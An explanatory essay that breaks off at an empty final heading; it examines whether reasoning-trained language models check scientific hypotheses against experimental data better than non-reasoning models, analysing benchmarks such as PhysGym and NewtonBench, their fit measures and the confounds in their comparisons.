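# Do reasoning-trained language models check hypotheses against experimental data better than non-reasoning models?

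## What does it mean for a language model to check a hypothesis against data?

Researchers test whether large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work out scientific laws from data. In a typical test, a simulator produces data from an equation that the model cannot see. The model either receives a set of measurements or chooses experiments and receives their results. It then submits an equation, which the researchers score.

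Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, and these models often score higher. In *PHYSGYM*, a benchmark of 97 physics problems, Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) suggested that this is because such a model can check its hypotheses while it reasons. To judge that explanation, we need to know what checking consists of and what the scores measure.

### The task

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam et al., 2025) alters 12 familiar physical laws to make 108 new ones, so that a model cannot simply recall the textbook version. In one altered law, the gravitational force between two masses falls with distance to the power 1.5 instead of distance squared. The model is told that the inputs are two masses and a distance. It can run up to ten rounds of experiments, testing at most 20 combinations of input values in each, and a simulator returns the force for every combination. The attempt ends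 when the model submits its law as a short Python function.

Other tests give the model the data. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same 118 scientific problems both with a fixed table of existing data and with a simulator that the model can query within a budget. A model given the table can compare its law only with the measurements it has, while the simulator also lets it pick a new setting at which the law might fail.

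### Four steps

A model attempting such a task goes through four steps, usually several times. It proposes a law as its current hypothesis, computes the law's predictions for particular inputs, compares them with the measured values, and then keeps, changes or drops the law. Checking, or verification, means the last three steps, so a model that submits its first proposal immediately has not checked it, even if the law is correct.

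One of the condensed transcripts that Zheng and colleagues print shows the whole loop. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, had to find the altered law of gravity and could run Python code. It started from the textbook law and wrote code that divided each measured force by the predicted one. If the textbook law held, every ratio would be 1. Some were, but others were 1.41, 3.16 and 31.6, which are the square roots of 2, 10 and 1,000. A textbook exponent that is too large by one half would produce these ratios at distances of 2, 10 and 1,000. The model then searched 71 possible exponents, found that 1.5 fit best, and submitted the correct law.

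Without the interpreter, GPT-4.1 collected plenty of data on the same law but still submitted the textbook inverse-square law. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to calculate precisely enough to find the exponent. The inverse-square law came up in both runs, but only the run with code shows the model comparing it with the measurements.

A model can also do the arithmetic in plain text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model with reasoning training, began another task by assuming that heat equals mass times specific heat times temperature change. It calculated the ratio of measured to predicted heat line by line and got 0.8 when the specific heat was 1, 2.3 when it was 2, and about 811 when it was 100. From this increase, it inferred that the specific heat should be raised to the power of 2.5. It then designed a new experiment to test the revised law, found that the law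 held, and submitted the law as its answer.

A model can compare a hypothesis with data and then ignore the result. In a second run on the heat law, this time with code, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the textbook law with the data and found that it didn't fit. It tried several simple variants, which didn't fit either, and still submitted the textbook law. Anyone counting comparisons would credit this run with a good deal of checking, even though their results had no effect on the answer.

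Huang and colleagues measured a related gap, between the law a model submitted and the best candidate law it had written down along the way, with both scored on data the model had never seen. On a scale from 0 to 1, the submitted law scored lower than the best candidate by an average of 0.14 for GPT-5.4-mini, and by only 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Some of this gap may be bad luck, since the model had no access to the data used to score the candidates. Still, proposing a good law is evidently a different skill from picking it out among the candidates.

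It also matters whether the model or other software performs each step. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), a benchmark of 80 simulated systems, gives the model a fitting program that estimates the constants in any law the model proposes and returns the error on each experiment. The model cannot run its own code. It proposes and revises, while software does the computing and most of the comparing, so a high score is weak evidence that the model could do those two steps itself. In NewtonBench, the model does all four steps, with or without an interpreter. Every model's prompt includes an instruction to verify hypotheses by comparing their output with the experimental results, so that instruction cannot explain a difference between models.

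### Reasoning models and thinking modes

A reasoning-trained model, or reasoning model, is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), to write out long reasoning before it answers. A thinking mode is a setting that lets a model write this reasoning, and some models can run with it on or off. A non-reasoning model either lacks the training or runs with thinking switched off. A model can use its reasoning to compute and compare, as Gemini did with its ratios, but it won't necessarily do so.

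### Measures of fit

Most studies score the final law a model proposes, without observing how the model checks it against the data. Many of these scores measure how far the law's predictions are from the measured values.

Suppose that experiments at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 give y = 2, 8, 18 and 32. The law y = 2x² fits exactly. A wrong law, the straight line y = 10x − 10, predicts 0, 10, 20 and 30, leaving residuals (measured minus predicted values) of 2, −2, −2 and 2.

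The mean squared error, or MSE, is the average of the squared residuals. With n observations, measured values yᵢ and predicted values ŷᵢ:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

The straight line has an MSE of 4, but this number depends on the units. If the same measurements were expressed in units a million times larger, every value would be a million times smaller and the MSE would fall to 0.000000000004, even though the line would be no better as a law.

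R², the coefficient of determination, removes the units by comparing the law with a very lazy rival, one that always predicts the mean of the measured values, ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

A law that fits the data perfectly has an R² of 1, and a law that predicts no better than the mean has an R² of 0. A law that predicts worse than the mean has a negative R², with no lower limit. In the example, the mean is 15 and the squared distances from it add up to 516. The line's squared residuals add up to 16, so its R² is 1 − 16/516, or about 0.97.

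The mean absolute percentage error divides the size of each residual by the measured value and averages the results, so a residual of a given size counts for more when the measured value is small. The line misses by 100% at x = 1 but by only 6% at x = 4, and the average is 36%.

Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, depends on order and not on distances. It is the number of pairs of observations that the law puts in the right order, minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1. The line rises wherever the data rise, so its tau is 1.

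The root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE) is the square root of the mean squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured values, after adding 1 to each value. For large values, it depends on the ratio between prediction and measurement, so predicting 2,000 instead of 1,000 adds about as much error as predicting 2 million instead of 1 million. This suits physical quantities that span many orders of magnitude.

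A third law is useful for comparison: y = 3x², which has the right form and the wrong constant.

| Law | MSE | R² | Mean absolute percentage error | Kendall's tau | RMSLE | Prediction at x = 10 (true value 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2x² | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| y = 10x − 10 | 4 | 0.97 | 36% | 1 | 0.56 | 90 |
| y = 3x² | 88.5 | 0.31 | 50% | 1 | 0.36 | 300 |

Which of the two wrong laws fits better depends on the measure. The straight line scores better on MSE, R² and percentage error, while y = 3x² scores better on RMSLE. Both score the same as the true law on Kendall's tau. A claim that one model's laws "fit better" than another's is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

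A single number also discards information that a careful check would use. The line's residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, which happens when someone fits a straight line to a curve. This pattern is evidence against the line, and a model can detect it by writing out the four residuals but not from the R² of 0.97 alone.

RMSLE has further weaknesses in practice. *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) rescored 576 attempts at NewtonBench tasks and found 14 submissions with an ordinary-looking RMSLE even though their equations returned no prediction at some inputs where the true law has a value. One returned predictions at only 770 of 4,259 of these inputs and still scored 0.957. The benchmark's code also drops the sign of each value before taking logarithms, so a law with the right magnitude but the wrong sign is not penalized.

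### Past data, held-out data and the true equation

The middle columns of the table all measure fit to observations that the model had already received. The last column is for an input outside those observations, where the line with an R² of 0.97 predicts less than half of the true value.

Held-out data are observations that researchers keep from the model and use for scoring. Zheng and colleagues compute RMSLE on a separate set of 5,000 inputs. Such data can lie near the old observations or far from them, and the distance matters a lot. At x = 2.5 the straight line predicts 15 where the true value is 12.5, a tolerable miss. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) separates the two cases in its equation-discovery task, with one set of data from the training regime and another from beyond the training range. Ji and colleagues go further out, with hidden tests that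 include starting conditions outside the ordinary range, interventions the model could not perform, and runs several times longer than the standard one.

One of their cases shows that revising a law to fit past data can make it worse at predicting new data. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash fitted its first and final models of two interacting populations to the same eight runs. The final model's error on those runs was 76% lower, while its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. Its new equation let one population grow without limit under conditions that the eight runs never reached.

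Symbolic accuracy is the share of tasks in which the proposed equation has the same mathematical form as the true one, regardless of how well it predicts the data. Benchmarks differ in how strictly they apply this. NewtonBench ignores the values of physical constants, so y = 3x² would count as correct and the straight line as wrong, even though the line has a much higher R². Chen and colleagues require an equation equivalent to the true one. NewtonBench uses another language model to compare the equations, and on a test set of 120 pairs that model agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time.

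An equation can predict data well without being the right one, even on demanding tests. Of the 230 final programs that passed Ji and colleagues' hidden tests, 224 had different terms from the true program. Mandve and Fernando gave GPT-4.1-mini an interpreter and tested it on easy tasks with and without software that selected the experiments and supplied numerical diagnostics. The software improved fit, lowering average RMSLE from 1.046 to 0.290, but symbolic accuracy was 54.2% in both conditions.

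### Three claims to keep apart

The statement that reasoning models are better at checking hypotheses runs together three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The simplest claim is that reasoning models score higher than non-reasoning models. Test results can settle this as long as it is clear whether the score measures fit to past data, fit to held-out data or symbolic accuracy.

A different claim is that reasoning models check more, meaning that they compute predictions and compare them with the data more often, or act on the comparison more reliably. Scores cannot settle this, because two models can get the same score after very different amounts of checking. Suppose both submit y = 2x², but one recognised the doubled squares at sight, while the other first tried a straight line, calculated the residuals and rejected it. The evidence has to come from what the models do before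 they answer, such as the reasoning they write, the code they run and the experiments they choose.

The strongest claim is that reasoning models score higher because they check more. This could be false even if they do score higher and check more, since the higher scores could come from greater knowledge of physics, fewer algebra mistakes, more informative experiments or more room to write. To test this causal claim, researchers have to change how much a model checks, keep everything else as constant as possible, and see whether the score changes.

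## How well did each model's laws fit past data in PhysGym?

In PhysGym, two reasoning models proposed laws that fit their earlier experiments better than a non-reasoning model's laws did. This held whether the models had a full description of the physical system or none. Chen and colleagues, who presented the benchmark at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, attribute the better fit to checking during reasoning. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the task setup and the models they compared.

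### The problems and the four levels

PhysGym's problems come from PHYBench, a set of physics problems with worked solutions, and Chen and colleagues turned each solution into a simulator. Of the problems, 39 are about mechanics and 31 about electricity. They have 4.7 input variables on average. The simulators add no measurement noise, so the true law fits every result exactly. The model can run up to 100 experiments per problem.

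The same problem can come with any of four levels of prior knowledge. The table shows them for a stretched spring, an example from Chen and colleagues' prompt.

| Level | Problem description | Variable descriptions | Variable names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How far an ideal spring extends under a force | F is the applied force in newtons, k is the spring constant in newtons per metre | F, k |
| 2 | "Unknown context" | As at level 1 | F, k |
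| 3 | "Unknown context" | Meaningless | F, k |
| 4 | "Unknown context" | Meaningless | var_1, var_2 |

At level 1, a model that is good at physics can in principle derive the law from the description without experiments. At level 4, it has only columns of numbers and the information that some physical equation produced them. Success at level 4 is therefore much better evidence that a model can learn from data.

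On every turn, the model receives the description, the variables, all its earlier results and its remaining budget. It returns the experiments to run next, its current formula, and a yes or no on whether to test that formula. The prompt offers no code interpreter, so the model has to do the arithmetic in text to compare its formula with the earlier results. PhysGym asks the model to deduce a formula and choose informative experiments but, unlike NewtonBench, doesn't explicitly tell it to make that comparison.

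### The oracle test

If the model answers yes, the software runs what Chen and colleagues call an oracle test. It calculates how well the formula fits the data, checks whether the formula is equivalent to the true equation, and returns both results to the model on the next turn.

Models could run more than one of these tests per problem, but neither the paper nor the documentation published with its code gives the limit used in the reported runs. In describing their experiments, Chen and colleagues write that the model may conduct "one oracle test", which probably means one per turn, since they report averages of up to 1.30 tests per solved problem. The prompt for each turn also includes the number of tests the model has left, which is 2 in the sample input, and the documentation describes a loop that repeats until the model solves the problem or exhausts its budget.

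The models seldom needed a second test on the problems they solved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average, 1.30 tests per problem over 20 solved problems at level 2. That makes 26 tests, so at least 14 of the 20 problems took only one. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 2.5 Flash needed only one test on at least 59 of the 64 problems it solved at level 1. Most of the correct laws were therefore correct before the oracle gave any feedback, for the non-reasoning model as well as the reasoning models. Chen and colleagues don't give these averages for unsolved problems, where the oracle's feedback may have mattered more.

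### Success rates

The main comparison covers three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with thinking on, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini ran with thinking set to high, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran with thinking off.

An algebra program checks whether a model's equation is equivalent to the true one, including the constants. A language model checks this separately, because the program sometimes fails to parse a correct formula. The problem counts as solved if either check finds the equations equivalent.

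Each reported success rate corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 97, which suggests that each model attempted each problem once per level. With so few problems, luck matters. For a success rate p on n problems, the standard error is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Gemini at level 1, p is 0.66 and n is 97, which gives a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. The table adds standard errors calculated this way alongside the published rates.

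| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 65.98% ± 4.8 | 49.48% ± 5.1 | 36.08% ± 4.9 | 30.93% ± 4.7 |
| o4-mini | 62.89% ± 4.9 | 41.24% ± 5.0 | 31.96% ± 4.7 | 27.84% ± 4.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 22.68% ± 4.3 | 20.62% ± 4.1 | 21.65% ± 4.2 | 12.37% ± 3.3 |

Gemini led Claude by 43 points at level 1 and by 19 points at level 4. The standard error of each gap is about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either. The evidence of a lead over Claude is weakest at level 3, where o4-mini was ahead by 10 points, only 1.6 times the standard error. The standard errors are calculated as if the models' results were independent, but all three models attempted the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison would probably be more precise. Gemini and o4-mini are too close to rank at any level.

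The reasoning models' lead in percentage points is by far the largest at level 1, where a model can derive the law from physics alone. The lead changes less in proportion, with Gemini solving 64 problems to Claude's 22 at level 1 and 30 to 12 at level 4. The level 1 gap could come largely from better derivations, with little help from the data. The level 4 gap of 15 to 19 points is smaller but is more direct evidence about checking, because the models have no description from which to derive a law.

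On the hardest problems, those with ten or more variables, Gemini and o4-mini succeeded only at level 1. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models depend on prior knowledge in complex cases and cannot design experiments good enough to replace it.

Chen and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger reasoning model than Flash. It solved clearly more problems than Flash at levels 1 and 2, where prior knowledge helps, but about as many at levels 3 and 4, where a model must rely on the data. This shows that a model can get better at physics problems without getting better at extracting a law from measurements. Because both models reason, the comparison cannot show what reasoning adds.

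Claude's results hardly change over the first three levels (22, 20 and 21 problems) and then fall to 12. Chen and colleagues infer that Claude makes little use of a rich description and is sensitive to the names of variables. The steady results over the first three levels fit the first inference. The drop from 21 to 12 is about 1.7 standard errors, so I would not conclude much from it.

The models also ran different numbers of experiments on the problems they solved. Gemini averaged 10.6 at level 1 and 20.6 at level 4, and o4-mini rose from 7.2 to 20.1. Claude rose from 7.5 at level 1 to 12.6 at level 2, then fell to 10.9 at level 4. Chen and colleagues suggest that Claude may be worse at using feedback, or may fail to explore more when it knows less. But these averages leave out failed problems, and Claude solved only 12 problems at level 4. At least one reasoning model also solved each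 of those 12, and they may be the ones that need few experiments.

Models sometimes solved a problem when given less information but failed it when given more. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that prior knowledge can hinder a model, and their case studies include plausible examples. With a single attempt per problem, though, some of these reversals are probably luck.

### Fit to past experiments

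A near miss and a wild guess both count as failures in a success rate, so Chen and colleagues also measured how closely the models' laws fit the data. Whenever a model submitted a law for an oracle test, they calculated the law's R² on all the experiments the model had run so far. They then took the highest R² among the laws the model had tested, which favours a model that tests more laws.

The reasoning models' laws fit past data better than Claude's at all four levels of prior knowledge. As prior knowledge decreased, the reasoning models' fit declined only modestly, while Claude's improved.

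Chen and colleagues plot these results but give no exact values in the text. They call the reasoning models' fit "significantly superior" but report no statistical test. The direction of the result is clear, but its size is not, and readers can't tell from the text how much of it might be noise.

Gemini's laws fit the data nearly as well at level 4 as at level 1, even though it failed to find the true equation for 67 of the 97 problems at level 4, more than twice as many as at level 1. Many of its level 4 laws must have been wrong but still fit the data well.

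Claude's results are odder because more information led to more correct laws but a worse fit overall. It found the true law for 22 problems at level 1 and for 12 at level 4. Since correct laws fit perfectly, its wrong laws must have fit much worse at level 1 than at level 4. If the plotted values are averages, a few very bad laws could be enough to cause this. For example, if 97 laws have an average R² of 0.8 and one of them drops to −50, the average falls to about 0.28.

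Chen and colleagues suggest that Claude anchors on prior information and fails to adjust to results that conflict with it. This would account for both parts of the pattern. Given a full description, Claude might derive laws from physics, sometimes incorrectly, and submit the incorrect ones despite the data. If it had only numbers, it would have to fit a formula to them, and such a formula can match the data fairly well even when its form is wrong.

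A less damning possible explanation is that a model with a promising derivation and a test to spare may reasonably submit its law to the oracle without first checking it by hand. Its submitted laws would then fit worse because it submitted them sooner. We would need to know what Claude did after the oracle returned a bad score to tell the two explanations apart, and Chen and colleagues do not report this.

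### The explanation

Chen and colleagues write that the reasoning models' better fit is expected, "as thinking models can verify their hypotheses during the reasoning process" and then adapt them to the results.

This is a sensible guess, because a model has access to all its earlier results when it submits a law. If the law fits those results badly, the model either never compared the two, compared them incorrectly, or submitted the law despite the mismatch. A poor fit is therefore a more direct sign of poor checking than a failure to find the true equation, since a model that checks carefully can still fail to find it.

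It is still an inference, because Chen and colleagues did not count how often a model calculated its law's predictions or compared them with the results. They also did not run a condition in which a model could reason but not check. They read parts of Gemini's reasoning for their case studies and printed two long passages, both on a problem about electric charge. Both come from Gemini's first turn, before it had run any experiments, so it had no results to check a law against.

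The closest thing to a measure of behaviour is the number of different formulas a model proposed on the way to a solution, which Chen and colleagues treat as a possible sign that the model adjusts its ideas in response to results. At level 4, the reasoning models averaged more formulas (1.83 for Gemini and 1.52 for o4-mini) than Claude (1.17). But at level 1, where Claude's laws fit worst, Claude had the highest average, 2.00 against 1.77 and 1.72.

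These averages again cover only solved problems, and they count only the formulas that a model returned at the end of a turn. If Gemini tried four laws while thinking, rejected three and returned the last, only the last would count. The averages therefore leave out the kind of checking that Chen and colleagues have in mind, and a model that did more of it might score lower.

A model can also achieve a better fit without checking its hypotheses. Every correct law contributes an R² of 1, however the model arrived at it. At level 1, Gemini had 64 such laws and Claude had 22, so Gemini would have a large advantage in fit even if it had derived all 64 from the description without looking at the data. Comparing fit on unsolved problems alone would remove this effect, but Chen and colleagues do not report that comparison. Level 4 is again more useful because a model there cannot derive the law from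 a description. It has to get a good fit from the numbers, whether by checking candidate laws or by being better at spotting patterns.

### Other differences between the models

Chen and colleagues gave all three models the same problems, prompt, budget of 100 experiments and temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. But the models differ in much more than reasoning.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only non-reasoning model in the study. In their conclusion, Chen and colleagues describe how "non-reasoning models" behave, but any quirk of Claude's would look like a property of the whole group. The three models also come from three companies, which trained them on different data with different methods, so they may differ in physics knowledge and skill at algebra.

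The models also had different token limits, with 50,000 for Gemini and o4-mini and 5,000 for Claude. Working out a law's predictions by hand for a dozen experiments uses tokens, so the limit could affect how much checking each model can do.

The reply format may have constrained Claude even more than the limit did. Chen and colleagues ask for a reply in JSON, a structured text format, with one entry each for the experiments, the decision to test and the formula, but none for intermediate work. A reasoning model can do pages of arithmetic before it starts this reply. If Claude followed the sample reply exactly, it had nowhere to calculate what its formula predicts, and it had to decide whether the formula was ready for testing before writing it down, because the sample puts the formula last. Chen and colleagues do not report whether Claude wrote anything outside the required entries.

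This makes their explanation more plausible in one respect, since the reasoning models clearly had a chance to check their laws and Claude may not have. It also makes the result harder to attribute to reasoning training, because Claude might have produced better-fitting laws without any change to its training if it had been given a higher limit and told to show its working.

The fit scores were computed from different data for each model, because each model chose its own experiments. This could work against the reasoning models. On solved problems at level 4, Gemini ran nearly twice as many experiments as Claude, and a wrong law is usually harder to fit to 20 results than to 10. On the other hand, a model that varies its inputs very little may never get results that contradict its law. A fairer test would score every model's laws on the same set of experiments.

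Chen and colleagues' code documentation lists both DeepSeek's chat model and its reasoning model, R1, among the models they have tried with PhysGym. Comparing those two would at least have removed the difference between companies, but the July 2025 paper includes results for neither.

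## What does a good fit to past data prove?

In PhysGym, the reasoning models' laws fit the data from their own experiments better than Claude's did, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the reasoning models were checking their hypotheses against the data. But a model can also get a good fit by using a flexible formula, making extra attempts, or running experiments that cover too narrow a range of conditions, and some measures of fit make almost any law look accurate.

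### Flexible formulas

A formula with enough adjustable constants can match almost any data. A straight line has two constants and can pass through any two points. A cubic curve has four, so if a model has only four observations, a cubic will fit them perfectly whatever the true law is. When there are more observations than constants, a good fit is some evidence for the formula, but several different laws often still fit the data.

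Huang and colleagues report one run where this happened to GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. It had 37 measurements of a ratio that describes how electric charge is distributed inside the proton. The measurements covered inputs up to 1.83, and the hidden test data covered inputs from 2.07 to 5.85. The model wrote code to fit six formulas, and each had a typical error of about 0.012 on the 37 measurements. But at an input of 5.85, their predictions ranged from 0.088 to 1.02.

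No comparison with the past data could have distinguished these formulas. GPT-5.4-mini also calculated what each would predict far outside the data, and it submitted one whose predictions fell smoothly. That formula scored 0.44 on the benchmark's scale, where 0.5 matches the best published formula and 1 is a perfect prediction. This was the third-best score among 14 models, eight of which scored zero.

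### Several tries

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of proposing a well-fitting law each time it tries. If it has k independent tries and only the best one counts, its chance of success is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)ᵏ

That gives 30% for one try, 51% for two and 83% for five. The model given five tries is no better at physics or checking than the model given one.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows how much extra attempts can help. It tests models in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. A model places particles in a world, observes how they move, and submits a law in Python and an explanation in words. It passes if the law predicts new motions accurately and the explanation is good. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds with one attempt, 36.8% with two and 50.0% with five. If every world had been equally hard, a second attempt would have raised the pass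 rate to 46%. The real gain was smaller because a model that fails on a hard world will probably fail on it again.

A model that compares several laws with the data and returns the best one has checked them. If the scoring software picks the best one, the model may never have compared any of them. PhysGym allows both, since a model can discard laws while it reasons and the software then picks the best of those the model tested. On solved problems, though, the model seldom tested more than one.

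### Experiments that cannot contradict the law

PhysGym's environment 310 is about a mirror that is already moving at close to the speed of light when more light hits it from behind. The model has to find the mirror's new velocity, β₁, from its old velocity, β₀ (both as fractions of the speed of light), the energy of the light, E, and the mirror's mass, m. The true law is:

β₁ = (u² − 1)/(u² + 1), where u = √((1 + β₀)/(1 − β₀)) + 2E/(mc²)

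Here c is the speed of light, and c² is about 9 × 10¹⁶ in standard units, so the light has almost no effect unless its energy is enormous. If a 1 kg mirror is moving at half the speed of light, 1,000 joules of light change β by about 10⁻¹⁴. It takes something like 10¹⁶ joules to raise β noticeably, from 0.5 to about 0.585.

At level 2, without the problem description, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose energies far too small for the mass, so the new velocity looked the same as the old one in all its initial results. The law β₁ = β₀ fits such data almost perfectly, so a model could check it against every result and find nothing wrong.

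Chen and colleagues report that Gemini's reasoning kept returning to this law. Gemini supposed that a correction was missing but never worked out where it might come from. Chen and colleagues think Gemini should have connected light and a fast mirror with relativity, then tried much larger energies. Gemini needed a better experiment here, and more checking of the old ones would not have provided it. None of the models solved this problem above level 1, which gives the full description.

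Environment 409 contains a milder case. The model has to find the density of electric charge, σ, at a distance r from the centre of a flat disc-shaped region of radius a. The other inputs are the field strength near the centre, E₀, and a physical constant, ε₀:

σ = 2ε₀E₀a/√(a² − r²)

At level 4, where the names are hidden, Gemini Flash ran 16 experiments and proposed 2·var_3/√(var_3² − 1), which leaves out three of the four inputs. The formula's mean squared error was below 10⁻⁵. The true law reduces to this formula when r and ε₀E₀ are both 1, so Gemini had presumably kept the other inputs at or near those values. When Chen and colleagues let it continue to 26 experiments, it found the correct law.

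Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake in one of Wiemann and colleagues' worlds, where the force between particles periodically reverses direction. In one run, it measured the particles over long periods, detected the oscillation and found the law within four rounds of experiments. In another, it guessed from measurements over short periods that the force was simply inversely proportional to distance. Its request to fit this law numerically failed with an error, and it then measured even shorter periods, in which the reversal is undetectable. It confidently submitted the wrong law after five of its 16 rounds.

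### A squared error below 10⁻¹⁷

At level 3 of environment 409, the models saw names such as ε₀ and r, but with meaningless descriptions. Gemini Flash, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all settled on incorrect laws, but Chen and colleagues report that the laws from Gemini Flash and o4-mini fit the observed data "very well", with mean squared errors below 10⁻¹⁷.

The output here is proportional to ε₀, whose real value is 8.85 × 10⁻¹², and small outputs lead to a small mean squared error. If a model used that value and set the field strength to 1, the outputs would be around 2 × 10⁻¹¹. A law that always predicted zero would then have a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻²², 25,000 times smaller than the reported threshold. Chen and colleagues mention that Gemini used the real value at level 2, but they don't give the values used at level 3.

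Each of the laws multiplies ε₀E₀ by a function of the ratio r/a. Chen and colleagues suspect that the variable names biased the models towards this form, but the true law also has it. The table shows the value of each function at several ratios, calculated from the published formulas.

| r/a | True law | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.010 | 1.904 | 2.005 | 1.975 |
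| 1/4 | 2.066 | 2.066 | 2.071 | 2.059 |
| 1/3 | 2.121 | 2.150 | 2.159 | 2.121 |
| 1/2 | 2.309 | 2.309 | 2.496 | 2.309 |
| 3/4 | 3.024 | 2.530 | 3.551 | 3.062 |
| 0.9 | 4.588 | 2.653 | 4.588 | 5.319 |

o4-mini's law is 8% too high at a ratio of 1/2 and 17% too high at 3/4. If the outputs had been ordinary numbers like 2 or 3, these errors would have given a mean squared error more than a thousand trillion times the reported threshold of 10⁻¹⁷. The outputs must therefore have been tiny, unless nearly all of o4-mini's 35 experiments fell where its curve crosses the true one. If they were tiny, the threshold is meaningless as a measure of fit. For ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the law has an R² of about 0.89, which is decent but far from perfect.

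Gemini Flash's law, by contrast, is exactly right at ratios of 1/4 and 1/2. Drawing a straight line through the squared outputs at these two ratios gives the law's constants. Flash's 20 experiments therefore probably included only these two ratios, in which case the law's error on them would be close to zero in any units. Gemini Pro's law is exactly right at 1/3 and 1/2, which suggests that Pro worked in much the same way.

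Gemini Flash evidently used its measurements carefully, since otherwise the constants would not come out exactly. But its 20 experiments covered only two ratios, which gives two points on the curve, and countless formulas pass through two points. At a ratio of 0.9, its formula predicts 42% too little charge. Here a near-perfect fit could be good evidence that the model checked its formula against the data, yet almost no evidence that the law is true.

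A near-perfect fit occasionally deserves more credit than it gets. In environment 716, a charged ball in a rotating tube, the true law contains the constant 4√(13/23), or about 3.00724. At level 2, Gemini Pro submitted a law of the right form but with 3.0072 as the constant, which Chen and colleagues present as a failure. The constant is off by only about 0.001%, so Gemini Pro had learned nearly everything it could from the measurements.

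### Fit and scientific validity

Fit to new data should be a better guide to the truth than fit to past data. Huang and colleagues tested how much better with SciLaws-Bench, a set of 118 problems based on current research in six disciplines. In the version with fixed data, 14 models proposed laws for real datasets, and each law received two scores. The fit score measures how well the law predicts held-out data. The validity score is the share of requirements the law meets on a checklist from the scientific literature, such as that a quantity must never be negative. A law gets zero for validity if it contains a hidden lookup table or uses too many fitted constants.

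In the version with a simulator, the score measures how much of a hidden equation the model recovered. The table gives average scores, in percent, for six of the models.

| Model | Fit to held-out data | Validity | Recovery of the hidden equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0 | 81.3 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1 | 80.9 | 48.1 |
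| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.2 | 72.5 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

GPT-4o-mini, the only non-reasoning model of the 14, came last on all three measures. It is also much older than the leading models, and its replies were limited to 8,192 tokens, compared with 65,536 for the others, so its last place is poor evidence about the effect of reasoning. Among the reasoning models, Claude Opus 5.5 scored nearly nine points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on fit, but the two were almost identical on validity.

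Huang and colleagues also compared pairs of the models' laws on each problem. Of 9,279 pairs in which one law fit better than the other, the better-fitting law was also more valid in only 53.6%, counting ties in validity as half. No association would give 50%. The agreement rose to 66.4% when the fit scores differed by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Counting ties as half pulls the result towards 50%, and ties are probably common. On the proton problem, for instance, seven of the eight laws that scored zero for fit satisfied every item on the checklist. The figure is therefore low both because the checklist is easy to satisfy and because fit is only weakly linked to validity. Still, choosing the better-fitting of two laws would pick the one that made more scientific sense only slightly more often than tossing a coin.

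One of the worst mismatches is in nuclear physics. Gold nuclei absorb neutrons more readily at certain energies, which show up in the data as peaks called resonances. Qwen3.7-Max, a model from Alibaba, submitted the best-fitting law of all 14 models for this problem, with a fit score of 0.73, so a model that judged laws by numerical error alone would have had good reason to keep it. But the law included a second resonance near 47 electronvolts that is not in the data. The law satisfied two of the five items on the checklist, and its validity score was zero because it also failed the test for lookup tables and excess constants.

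### Accurate predictions with poor explanations

Wiemann and colleagues scored explanations directly. They used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to score each explanation against a human-written rubric, and they report the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, with a squared error of 0.002 relative to the spread of the particles' motion, against 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7. But Claude Opus 4.7 had the higher explanation score, 0.61 against 0.59 for GPT-5.5.

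Wiemann and colleagues conclude that a model can predict accurately without understanding. The gap in explanation scores is too small to support this, given the standard error of 0.03 on each score, and the judge was a Claude model. The effect of additional experiments is more convincing. After four rounds, GPT-5.5's predictions kept getting more accurate, but its explanations did not improve significantly. Claude improved on both measures up to 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants.

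In one world, the force weakens with distance more slowly than it would under an inverse-square law. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 nevertheless proposed an inverse-square law, with one constant for the overall strength of the force. After the software fitted that constant, the law's mean squared error on new trajectories was only 0.0005, and it passed the prediction test easily. The explanation scored 0.50 because it had the wrong relation between force and distance. As with the proton formulas, a constant fitted to the data can compensate for a wrong form, at least over the distances the test covers.

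### Choosing among candidate laws

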